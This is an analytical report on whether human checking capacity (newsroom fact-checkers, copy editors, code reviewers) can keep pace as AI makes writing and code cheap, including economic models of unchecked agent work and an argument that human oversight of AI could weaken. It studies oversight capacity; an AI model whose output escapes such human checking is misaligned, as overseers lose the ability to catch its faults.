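# Human checking capacity when AI makes production cheap: fact-checking, code review and the supply of evaluators for AI oversight

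## Producing and checking, and what it means to separate them

Most organisations that publish articles or ship software have someone other than the author check the work before release. Magazines employ fact-checkers, newspapers have traditionally run copy desks, and programmers read each other's code. AI systems can now write text and code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company where about 90% of proposed code changes carried the company's "created by AI" label by April 2026. Much of the work such tools leave for people is checking, and it is unclear whether the human capacity for it will hold up. Many methods of training and supervising AI systems also depend on people who can tell good output from bad.

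### One change and one article

Google has published a step-by-step account of how a change to its software gets from one engineer's workspace into the shared code. The engineer writes the change and uploads a snapshot with a description, and the review tool compares the new lines with the old ones. Automated tools can comment before any colleague sees the change. The engineer then sends it to one or more reviewers, who attach comments to particular lines. The engineer revises the change, uploads a new snapshot and replies to the comments, and this process may repeat several times. Once a reviewer has marked the change "looks good to me" and the engineer has resolved the remaining comments and obtained the remaining approvals, the engineer can add it to the shared code.

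That step requires three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows good practice. In most reviews one person gives all three approvals, and an author who is an owner and has the language qualification needs only the first from a colleague.

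Checking an article at *The New Yorker* takes longer. Peter Canby, who ran the magazine's fact-checking department, described the process in a 2002 lecture, *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*. Before publication, editors edit the piece, copy editors go over the language, and a checker examines the whole piece in detail. The checker first asks the writer how the piece came together and collects the sources, notes, tapes and transcripts. The checker then verifies names and dates before turning to the documents, for example to make sure the writer read a geological survey report correctly. The checker also telephones the people who appear in the article and goes over the information in their quotes, but never reads them the quotes themselves, because people who dislike how they sound tend to take back what they said. At *The Atlantic*, a check takes a few hours for a very short article and weeks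 or even months for a complex one with legal risks (The Atlantic, 2024).

In both places, the checker is someone other than the person who did the work. But Google's reviewer is another engineer who also sends out changes for review, while Canby's checker is employed to check.

### How much checking, how close and how good

Production means making the thing that someone will check, such as an article, a code change or an AI model's answer. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether that thing is correct, safe and what people wanted. The last part is easy to overlook when, for example, code runs without a fault but solves the wrong problem.

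Code review does more than catch bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers and team awareness among the purposes of review. Google ranks the understandability of code above its correctness as a reason to review. A team that reviews less may therefore lose some of these benefits even if no extra bugs get through.

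Checking capacity is the amount of competent checking that the available people can do in a given time. Counting the checkers can give a badly misleading measure of it, partly because the work per item varies. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) collected guidelines from several publications. Those of *Discover* magazine allow three to four hours to check a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. At those rates, one checker with a 40-hour week could check ten to thirteen short items (2,400 to 3,100 words in total) or a little over one and a half features (nearly 5,000 words).

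Tools also change how much one checker can do. In Columbia Journalism Review's *In the era of fake news, where have all the fact-checkers gone?* (2018), Cathy Garrard, research director of two women's magazines, recalled that a checker used to get three or four stories for an entire issue, but with the internet she could check two or three in a day. Robert Scheffler, who ran research at *Esquire* with two associates and an occasional freelancer, thought seven checkers would have nothing to do.

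Headcounts are an even worse measure of checking capacity in software, because most of the checkers are programmers who review code as part of their working hours. A list of job titles would show almost none of this time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational company and found that the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that reviews at Google take thousands of developer-years every year.

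Coverage is the share of output that a person checks, and depth is how closely that person examines each item. A short-staffed department can give up either one. After its last round of cuts, *Esquire*'s research team reduced its coverage by leaving the fashion credits at the back of the magazine to the fashion staff. Another checker told Columbia Journalism Review that the staff at a weekly had time to check only hard facts such as names and titles, which is a loss of depth. Depth can also fall without any cuts. One research editor recalled that checkers used to call Harvard to confirm that someone had graduated, and said that they now accept a LinkedIn page. Some of the speed gained from the internet may therefore come from shallower checking rather than greater capacity.

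The last of the four is how well people check, meaning how many of the existing faults they catch. It is the hardest to observe. Canby and a colleague once spent two months checking excerpts from Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War, working through sources that filled twenty-five file cabinets, and found nothing to correct. An outsider who saw only the empty list of corrections could not have told whether Sheehan was very accurate or the checkers were inattentive.

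Software logs have the same weakness. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approves the change without commenting. The distinction is useful but only a rough sign of depth, because a reviewer who reads every line and has no objection leaves the same record as one who approves after ten seconds.

### Two kinds of unbundling

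Unbundling is the separation of checking from production, so that different people or machines do each. It comes about in two quite different ways.

In unbundling by specialisation, an organisation hands the checking to specialists, such as a newspaper's copy desk, a magazine's fact-checking department or a software company's test team. The usual argument for this is that specialists have more distance from the work, since a journalist and an editor who have spent months on a story may be too close to it to see what is wrong with a source (Borel and colleagues). Another argument is efficiency. The former editor of *Us Weekly* told Columbia Journalism Review that designated checkers let writers move straight on to the next story. *Is the software testing role relevant?* (Josyula and Li On Wing, 2018) reports that Microsoft once had one tester for every two developers.

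In journalism, "fact-checking" can mean two things. Internal fact-checking is the checking a publication does on its own work before publishing it. External fact-checking, done by groups such as PolitiFact and Snopes, examines claims that politicians and others have already made in public. External fact-checking can boom even as internal fact-checking collapses, and the checkers and copy editors whom newsrooms have lost did the internal kind.

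The other route is unbundling by automation, in which AI takes over production and people who used to do both jobs keep only the checking. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, call this the production-to-evaluation shift. They compare it to earlier automation that turned pilots and plant operators from controllers into monitors, and they cite programmers for whom working with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, felt like a "proofreading task". They add that the shift is relative, since writing a good prompt is still production.

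Code review is the clearest case of this separation when AI writes the code. Its unit is the pull request, a proposed change to a body of code that others can review before anyone merges it. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) explains that Google's engineers call much the same thing a "changelist" and Facebook's call it a "diff". Reviewers inspect the change, comment on it, and accept it, reject it or wait for a better version. Each change therefore has an author and a separate reviewer, but writing and reviewing are not separate occupations. Google expects every engineer to do both. When an AI agent writes the changes, the same engineer is left with prompting and reviewing, even if nobody has created a checking department.

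It can even be unclear who the producer is. A developer who asks an agent for a change and reads the result could be counted as the change's author or as its first reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in public data from the code-hosting site GitHub, whether agent-written pull requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on which label is used.

Specialisation and automation carry different risks. Under specialisation, checkers hold separate posts, which an employer can abolish. Reporters keep writing whether or not they have a copy desk, so the history of newsrooms can show what employers do with separate checkers when money is short, but it offers little evidence about whether people who stop writing become worse at recognising bad writing. That is the pressing question under automation.

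An organisation can also reverse specialisation by cutting its specialist checkers and having producers check their own work, which is called re-bundling. Microsoft's internal IT division merged its developers and testers into one role. According to Microsoft's blog post *Don't Call My Baby Ugly*, the rule changed from never testing your own code to "test your own code!" In Microsoft's *Not a tester any more*, a tester turned developer described "combined engineers", with no dedicated testers or test teams, as the major trend inside the company.

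The *New York Times* made a similar but less complete change in 2017. It offered buyouts with the aim of "reducing layers of editors", as the journalism institute Poynter (2017) reported. Within a week, a staff memo that Poynter also published made the editors on news and features desks responsible for all aspects of a story, up to the polished version. The work went to these desk editors rather than to reporters. Checking can continue after re-bundling. Microsoft's merged role "owns coding and testing equally", and a company that employs no testers may still do a good deal of testing. But a second person no longer checks the work, and outsiders can no longer easily see how much checking takes place.

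### The argument about AI oversight

People who build AI systems also need checkers, called evaluators, whose judgement of AI output helps to train, test or approve a system. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on work too hard or too plentiful for them to judge unaided. For instance, a second AI model might point out flaws in the first one's answer before a person decides. The worry is that the supply of people fit to be evaluators could shrink just as the need for them grows. The full argument for this worry has five premises.

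1. **Cheap generation makes output grow faster than checking.** Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on this claim. The cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost to verify, which is what it costs to have a competent person check an output, including the wait until errors show, stays tied to human time. Their measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can affordably do minus the share people can affordably check, and they expect it to widen.

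2. **Employers cut separate checking roles when budgets tighten.** A checker's salary is easy to see and an error that never reached print is not. One editor who wanted to hire a full-time fact-checker told Borel and colleagues that everyone on the site agreed it would greatly improve the work, and that management wanted a clearer idea of how it would make money.

3. **The skill to check comes from producing.** Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work, so that a firm which automates its junior jobs also stops training its future checkers. The idea is older than generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest remaining tasks and wears away, through disuse, the skills those tasks require.

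4. **AI oversight needs skilled human evaluators.** Handing work to an AI does not by itself remove the need for someone to evaluate it, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out, and users who evaluate too little may accept wrong recommendations. The premise adds that the someone has to be good at it.

5. **AI checkers cannot fill the gap.** For Catalini and colleagues, using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", because the machine that checks may share the blind spots of the machine that produced.

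The conclusion is that human oversight of AI weakens as AI takes over production.

"Weakens" could mean that people check a smaller share of what AI produces, check it less closely, or miss more of what is wrong, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The argument also depends on some premises more than others. The first requires no change in the checkers, since the same number of equally able people would check a smaller share of the output, or check it less closely, if output grew enough. Employers' cuts and fading skill would each reduce the supply of checking separately, so the argument could still hold in a milder form if one of those premises were false. It would fail without the fifth premise, because a shortage of skilled people does much less harm to oversight if AI systems can check as well as a skilled person and people have good grounds for believing that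 they can.

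## Why cheap generation puts pressure on checking

Checking may fall behind production if production becomes cheaper faster than checking does. Catalini and colleagues argue that it will, and in February 2026 they published a formal model of the consequences. The model gives a clear reason why a firm might knowingly release unchecked work, but the reasoning depends on some debatable assumptions. Standard economics also offers an argument for the opposite outcome, in which firms hire more checkers because checking has become the scarce part of the job.

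### The two costs

The model treats the economy as a range of tasks, each with its own pair of costs. The cost to automate, written c_A, is the price of having an AI agent do the task:

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H is the task's complexity, roughly how many different things someone would have to measure to do it well. Business strategy has a high H. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is knowledge that firms keep to themselves, such as logs of unusual cases. Doubling either computing power or total knowledge halves the cost.

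The cost to verify, c_H, has a different form:

c_H = w(S) × t / S

S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage for someone with that experience, and t is the delay before an error becomes apparent. The delay ranges from milliseconds, when a compiler rejects a faulty program, to years, when a venture capital investment goes bad. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict how a piece of work will turn out. The formula does not include computing power, so cheaper computing lowers c_A but does not change c_H.

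Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay before errors would come out, which might be five years for an investment, as part of the cost of checking, even if the reading takes an afternoon. They reason that the checker stays answerable for the work throughout that time and that this risk has a price.

An employer gives a task to an agent when the agent's cost, c_A, is below the human wage, w. The employer pays for a human check when the cost of the check, c_H, is below B, the most that checking the task is worth to them. Across all tasks, m_A is the share that meet the first condition, and m_H is the share that meet the second. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share that meet both. The measurability gap is m_A − m_H.

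The gap can understate how much AI work is too expensive to check. Suppose AI can affordably do half of all tasks and people can affordably check only the other half. The gap is then zero, although nobody can afford to check anything the AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which they write as m_A − s_v. They use the gap as a stand-in because the two quantities become equal once AI can affordably do every task.

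### Four zones of work

The two thresholds, w and B, divide all tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Can people check within budget? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Agents do the work and people check it |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | Agents do the work and nobody checks it |
| Artisan zone | No | Yes | People do work that others can afford to check |
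| Pure tacit zone | No | No | People do work that nobody can afford to check |

Extra computing power moves tasks out of the two human zones, from the artisan zone to the safe industrial zone and from the pure tacit zone to the runaway risk zone.

If experience, wages and budgets stay the same, cheaper automation raises the verifiable share, because agents take over checkable tasks as well as uncheckable ones. The share falls only if checking becomes more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen as automation removes the routine work that gives people experience. Without that loss of experience, the cost formulas support a milder worry, that the amount of unchecked AI work grows while people can still afford to check every task they could before.

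This example uses invented numbers to compare two tasks: writing a short function that converts dates between formats, and deciding how often to inspect the joints of a bridge. A test exposes any mistake in the function within 36 seconds, while a mistake in the inspection schedule takes two years to show. Each task takes a person an hour, at a wage of $100. For both tasks, the checker's experience S is 10, the stock of knowledge A + K_IP is 10, and the budget B for the check is $1,000. H is 2,000 for the function and 5,000 for the bridge.

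| | Date function | Bridge inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before errors show (t) | 0.01 hours | 17,520 hours |
| Cost to automate when K_C = 1 | $200 | $500 |
| Cost to automate when K_C = 100 | $2 | $5 |
| Cost to verify | $0.10 | $175,200 |

People do both tasks when K_C is 1, because an agent would cost more than $100, but agents do both when K_C reaches 100. Somebody still checks the date function then, because the check costs ten cents, well within the budget, but nobody pays to check the bridge decision.

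The bridge check was just as unaffordable when an engineer, rather than an agent, made the decision. But in the model, human work counts as sound without a check, while agents' work counts only if people can verify it. So the danger in this zone depends on agents being less trustworthy than the people they replace. It also depends on how much the checker charges for waiting. If the checker can do other jobs in the meantime and charges only 0.5% of the wage for each hour of staying answerable, the bridge check costs $876, which is within budget.

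### When skipping the check pays

A cautious employer could keep people on the tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues think most will not, because the savings go to the employer and much of the harm goes to others. They write the total harm as

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of work that agents do, s_v now stands for the checkable share of that work, and τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want. If τ were 1, unchecked work would do no harm at all.

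Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using an unchecked agent saves a firm $1,000 but carries a 2% chance of causing $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $4,000, so society loses $3,000 on average. But if the law and the market make the firm pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $400, and it gains $600 on average by skipping the check. Checking also produces tools and precedents that other firms can use for free, which gives each firm another reason to check too little. If buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, careful sellers also have trouble charging enough to cover their costs.

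This is the most solid part of the paper because it assumes only that firms pay less than the full cost of their mistakes, which is also how economists usually explain pollution. It holds even if the cost formulas are not exactly right. The same reasoning limits the claim, since a firm that bears the cost of its own faults has good reason to pay for worthwhile checks. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect employers to keep hiring expert checkers in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where liability or regulation makes failure expensive. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance to raise B in other fields.

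### Experts who cost more than they save

An experienced checker works faster and also earns more. Catalini and colleagues use the name "verification cost disease" for the case where pay rises faster than speed. They write the wage as w_0 × S^ζ, where w_0 is a base wage and ζ (zeta) says how steeply pay rises with experience. The cost to verify then becomes

c_H = w_0 × t × S^(ζ − 1)

A check by a more experienced checker costs more if ζ is above 1 and less if ζ is below 1, but the paper gives no estimate of ζ. A checker with twice the experience takes half the time. If ζ is 1.5, that checker earns 2.8 times as much an hour, so the check costs 41% more. If ζ is 0.5, the checker earns 1.4 times as much an hour, so the check costs 29% less.

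With a value above 1, checking would also become cheaper as experience declined, whereas the argument about lost training requires it to become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues get that increase by holding the wage fixed. Read literally, the formula would even make a novice the cheapest checker, because experience in this model makes a check faster but never makes it catch more faults. We can therefore learn something from the cost to verify about how much checking people can afford, but very little about how well they check.

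The formula for c_H also leaves out reading time. A magazine's fact-checker spends hours on documents and phone calls, no matter how soon an error would come out after publication. A formula based only on the delay before errors appear would rate a very long program with instant tests as needing almost no effort to check. Catalini and colleagues discuss volume in their prose but leave it out of the formula. They point out that one person can judge the output of one agent but doesn't have enough hours to judge a hundred at once. This is probably the more familiar bottleneck in editing and code review.

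The model's costs, budgets and rate at which experience fades are not fitted to data, and several of its mathematical forms were chosen because they are easy to work with. It is still useful for explaining how a shortage of affordable checking could arise, but not for estimating how large the shortage is or determining whether it has begun.

### The case for more checkers

When one input to production becomes cheap, the things people use alongside it usually become more valuable. Bakers, for example, benefit from cheap flour. By this reasoning, a large supply of cheap code should make a good reviewer worth more, and firms should want more reviewing.

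Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, develop this idea for jobs made up of several tasks. The name comes from a 1993 theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Their model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

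Suppose a programmer has ten hours to split between writing and checking code, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the product is the two qualities multiplied. Five hours of each gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine writes at quality 5, the programmer can check for all ten hours, and the value rises to 50. Each hour of checking now adds 5, and it would add 8 if the machine wrote at quality 8. Better machines therefore raise the value of human checking, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when automation is partial. The example also shows why adoption can come in jumps. A machine that writes below quality 2.5 is not worth using, because even ten hours of checking would leave the value below 25. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similar threshold from the gains of letting AI do several neighbouring steps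 in one go.

Catalini and colleagues' equations have much the same effect, because they combine checkable and uncheckable work so that more of one raises the value of the other. If the two have equal weight, four times as much verified agent work doubles the value of an extra unit of human oversight. The disagreement is about whether firms will pay for that oversight. In the O-ring model an unchecked product is worth nothing, but in practice a firm can still sell one if customers cannot see the faults or if the faults hurt somebody else.

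Checking can also become more valuable without firms hiring more checkers. In the example, the programmer spends twice as long on checking and the firm hires nobody. AI tools also may not always raise the value of human judgement. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that they replace the skill of carrying out work, and may or may not complement judgement, depending on the tool.

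Rising pay for expert checkers is compatible with both accounts, and the number of checkers may grow slowly under either because experience takes years to build. What happens to unchecked work would be better evidence. If firms treat checking as essential, unchecked work will wait in a queue and releases will lag behind production. If firms profit from skipping checks, releases will keep up with production and a smaller share of work will be checked. Comparing industries would also help. Catalini and colleagues' account implies that spending on checks per item should hold up where firms pay for their own faults and fall where outsiders do. The scarce-complement argument implies that this spending should rise wherever customers care about quality, even without any change in the law.

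### How far releases lag behind code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on such a lag. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their coding activity with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools each of them used. The tools include autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take an assignment and submit a pull request.

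They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many developers who seemed not to have adopted a tool in the same year could have been using AI privately. They followed weekly activity for 30 weeks after adoption and prefer the estimates from weeks 21 to 30, after the initial burst of experimenting has died down.

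| Change in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Published summaries of the study give figures that seem to conflict. MIT Sloan reports 180% more coding activity (commits), 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These are cumulative figures that add up the separate effects of the tools. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases for interactive agents alone. LeadDev wrongly attributes the 741% to autonomous agents.

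The cumulative rises of 180% in commits and 30% in releases should be compared with care, because the first includes commits by autonomous agents and the second doesn't separate out releases that those agents made possible. Without the agents' commits, the rise in commits is about 145%, still much larger than the rise in releases.

The headline numbers also overstate how much more code there is to check, because each developer's percentage change counts equally. Going from one commit a week to two weighs as much as going from 100 to 200. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions overall by only 3.6%.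 Still, Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 the monthly totals of merged pull requests and new projects across GitHub both rose well above their earlier trend.

### Is scarce review the reason?

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bottleneck in the human stages of the work. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In the fitted model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if everything after the writing stage stayed the same.

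That estimate is weaker evidence than it may appear. It comes from fitting two parameters to the autocomplete figures, in a model that already assumes the gains shrink because human input is limited. The model also assumes that AI output which needs review is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, so we cannot use it to tell whether developers are releasing code without review, which Catalini and colleagues expect them to do.

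The timing of the drop also fits poorly with an explanation based on code review. With interactive agents, the effect has already shrunk from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests before a colleague would normally review the work. Developers check the agent's work themselves before opening a pull request, and this may well take up much of their time. But a shortage of colleagues to review the code could explain only the remaining fall, from 65% to 20%.

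Wordy code accounts for some of the early drop, because AI agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job. But wordiness cannot explain the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits.

Releases are an awkward measure. A project that publishes monthly can put three times as many changes into each version without publishing more often. Most developers in the sample published no releases in the eleven weeks before they adopted a tool, so the researchers had to leave them out of the release estimate. For the tools behind the interactive-agent figures, the samples total roughly 14,000 developers for releases and 121,000 for commits. Releases may also take longer to appear, since the effect on them builds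 gradually over the 30 weeks.

Much of the extra code may also not be worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are worse or people have limited attention for new apps, and the researchers could not tell which. Either way, a developer with a half-finished project and no likely users has little reason to finish and release it, however many reviewers are available.

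The lag in releases fits the view that people hold work back until somebody has dealt with it, and it is some evidence against the idea that unchecked code now goes straight to users. But the study did not measure how long people spent checking, or whether anyone read a given change before it was merged. The rise in merged pull requests could mean that reviewers are doing more work, or that they are reading less of what they approve.

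## What happened to fact-checkers and copy editors

The web cut the cost of publishing long before AI cut the cost of writing. A monthly magazine had a fixed number of pages to fill, but its website has room for dozens of new articles a day. News organisations therefore have a longer record than software companies of what happens to checking when output grows and money is short. They lost a great many checkers, although the most widely quoted figure exaggerates how much worse copy editors fared than their colleagues.

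### The 46% fall

The American Society of News Editors used to run a yearly census of newsrooms at US daily newspapers. Citing that census, Poynter reported that the number of copy editors fell by 46%, from 10,676 in 2002 to 5,675 in 2012. Over the same decade, the number of reporters fell by 26% and supervisors by 24%. On these figures, the number of copy editors per 100 reporters fell by 28%, from 44 to 31.

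But the 46% fall compares different groups of people. The 2002 count covers copy and layout editors, while the 2012 count of 5,675 almost certainly covers copy editors alone. The census added online producers to the category in 2007 and split it into "copy editors" and "producers/designers" in 2012, as the tables in the American Press Institute's *How were journalists of color represented across different newsroom roles?* show. The institute, which later took over the survey, lists 8,866 people in the combined category for 2012 in *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* The four job groups add up to the census total of 40,566 only with that figure, not with 5,675.

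Using 8,866 instead gives a fall of only 17%, and a rise from 44 to 49 per 100 reporters. That comparison is also unreliable. Between the 2011 and 2012 censuses, the combined category grew by 870 people while the photographers and artists category lost 720, so some graphic artists were probably reclassified. Comparing only years with the same definition is safer.

| Census years | Who was in the copy-editing category | Change in that category | Change in reporters | Copy-editing staff per 100 reporters |
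|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Copy and layout editors | −2% | −1% | 43.6 to 43.1 |
| 2007–2011 | The same plus online producers | −28% | −24% | 45.9 to 43.2 |
| 2012–2015 | Copy editors, producers and designers | −21% | −16% | 49.0 to 46.0 |

The category shrank slightly faster than the number of reporters in all three periods. Combining the three changes gives about 13% fewer copy-editing staff per reporter in 2015 than in 2002, but this leaves out any real change in the two years when the definition changed.

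Copy editors themselves probably did worse than that, because the category also includes people who design pages and run websites. The institute publishes separate figures for copy editors only in its tables on journalists of colour, who made up about an eighth of newsroom staff. Among them, the number of copy editors fell by 24% between 2012 and 2015 (from 665 to 507) and the number of reporters by 15%, while the number of producers and designers rose by 4%. If the rest of the workforce followed the same pattern, newspapers were losing copy editors while keeping producers and designers.

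### Checkers the census missed

Many newspaper chains moved copy-editing and design into central hubs, each serving several papers. A copy editor who moved to a hub could disappear from the census without leaving the trade. Poynter (2015) reported that the society surveyed ten hubs that year and all ten replied, but that its executive director was less sure it had identified every hub. The census may therefore overstate the loss of copy editors. It also does not measure how much time a hub editor had for each article.

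The numbers were also estimates. For its 2012 census, the American Society of News Editors received replies from 985 of 1,386 daily papers and projected figures for the others from papers of similar circulation (*Total and minority newsroom employment declines in 2011*, 2012). By 2015 only 43.8% of papers replied, and some complained that they could not tell where a web producer belonged in a list of traditional jobs. In 2016 the society stopped estimating total employment and began phasing out its reports by job category (Poynter, 2016). So we can't use this series to track copy editors after 2015.

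In 2008 the Pew Research Center's *The Changing Newsroom*, a survey of senior newsroom executives, reported that 42% of newspapers had cut copy editors in the previous three years and 12% had added some. Among larger papers, 67% had cut copy editors and 2% had added some. Fewer papers had cut photographers (31%) or general editors (30%). These are shares of papers rather than jobs, so a paper that lost one copy editor out of ten counts the same as one that closed its copy desk.

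The census shows no such decline in those years. Its copy-editing category grew from 10,492 people in 2005 to 10,664 in 2008, probably because it began to include online producers in 2007, as newspapers were building up their websites. In Pew's survey, 57% of papers had put more resources into web-only editing.

Some newspapers later closed their copy desks. According to Vento's *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*, the *New York Times* did so in 2017, and the *Texas Tribune* laid off its whole copy desk in August 2023. But the *Los Angeles Times* kept a traditional desk, and the *New York Times* created a "flex" desk for style and standards in 2019. Where the desks closed, reporters and their editors took over the work. Merrill Perlman, a former copy chief of the *New York Times*, told Vento that everyone who now touches a story has a stake in it, which was not true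 of the copy editor. In an interview with the journalist Natascia Lypny, quoted by Poynter, Perlman also complained that newspapers neither acknowledged the gap left by laid-off copy editors nor invested in training to fill it.

### Editors and proofreaders in the federal job counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes much more recent figures, which count jobs on employers' payrolls. It has two relevant occupational categories, but neither is limited to copy editors or fact-checkers. "Editors" covers many kinds of editorial work, and "proofreaders and copy markers" covers people who look for errors in text that is ready for print but excludes those who mainly edit copy.

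| Occupation | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors, all industries | 106,520 (2002) | 91,690 (2025) | −14% |
| Editors in publishing | 66,780 (2008) | 38,400 (2023) | −42% |
| Proofreaders, all industries | 25,310 (2002) | 4,580 (2025) | −82% |
| Proofreaders in publishing | 5,690 (2002) | 1,220 (2025) | −79% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives the counts of proofreaders and editors for 2002. The May 2008 edition and a release for May 2023 give the number of editors in publishing. The figures for 2025 are also the bureau's, which the pay-data site Wagedex republished in *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary* (2026) and *Editor Salary*.

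Overall employment of editors has held up fairly well, partly because many now work outside publishing, but payroll jobs for proofreaders have nearly disappeared. Payroll counts exaggerate the loss of checking capacity, however, because they leave out freelancers. The bureau's employment projections, which include the self-employed, put the number of proofreaders at 8,500 in 2025, nearly twice the number on payrolls. The projected decline by 2035 is only about 100.

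The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14,670 editors, 15,250 reporters and 600 proofreaders at newspapers in May 2023, or 96 editors per 100 reporters. In the 2002 newsroom census, supervisors and staff in the copy-editing category together numbered 98 per 100 reporters. The two sources define jobs differently, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the number of editors of all kinds fell at roughly the same rate as the number of reporters. The typical reporter probably still has an editor, but is less likely to have a separate copy editor who hasn't already worked on the story.

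### Less checking for each article

Staff per reporter is also a poor guide to how much checking each article gets, because reporters began to produce more. Pew reported that in 2008 the *Miami Herald* expected its newsroom to supply six outlets, including two websites, a public broadcasting station and an instant news service. Elise De Los Santos, a former copy editor at the *Chicago Tribune*, told Vento that copy-editing faded there because too few people remained to do the same amount of work.

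Magazines offer the clearest evidence, because the same publisher often runs a print edition and a website under different rules. In 2010 the Columbia Journalism Review's *Tangled Web* reported survey responses from 665 of about 3,000 consumer magazines. Of those that responded, 59% copy-edited online articles less rigorously than print articles or not at all, including 11% that did no online copy-editing. Independent web editors chose the online content at only about a fifth of the magazines. At those magazines, 40% of respondents said fact-checking was less rigorous online, and 17% said there was none.

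Several years later, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Magazines find there's little time to fact-check online* reported that print articles still got a full check and online articles a spot check at most, according to research editors at more than a dozen magazines. *Mother Jones* gave online commentary an "express" check of names, numbers, titles and timelines. *The Nation* asked expert writers to recheck their own facts. *Wired* had people trained as fact-checkers write most of its original online articles, but generally had no second person check them.

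Research chiefs told Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 how they decided what to skip. Lori Segal oversaw checking at *Allure* and *Teen Vogue*, whose websites together published 55 to 70 posts a day. She compared her method to triage, with her team concentrating on basic facts and legally risky or sensitive material, and relying on the links in an online article to judge its sources. She would spend a couple of days pursuing a fact that was hard to verify for print, but online she deleted it. Cutting unverified claims protects accuracy but gives readers less information, so shallower checking need not lead to more errors.

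*The New Yorker* had a fact-checking staff of 17, and a group of four handled the website. Editors and copy editors vetted most online pieces, and some got the full fact-check. A print checker joined the online group every two weeks to keep print and online standards consistent.

*Us Weekly* made much deeper cuts, according to Stephanie Fairyington, its former research chief, who lost her own job when American Media bought the magazine in 2017. The website had employed two research editors, three freelance checkers and a weekend checker. After the sale, the company kept one research editor for about 60 posts a day, which would have given him eight minutes per post in an eight-hour day. It let him go within four months and had not replaced him when her account appeared.

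Not every survey found a gap between print and digital. Borel and colleagues surveyed editors at 79 outlets that cover science and found formal fact-checking at 66% of print publications and 68% of digital ones. These figures are the share of outlets with a formal process, not the share of articles that went through it. In interviews, the researchers found that the divide was between long features and short news items. Several outlets checked features line by line but relied on editors to notice if something in a news item sounded wrong. A website full of short news items will therefore get less checking than a magazine of long features, even if both have a formal process.

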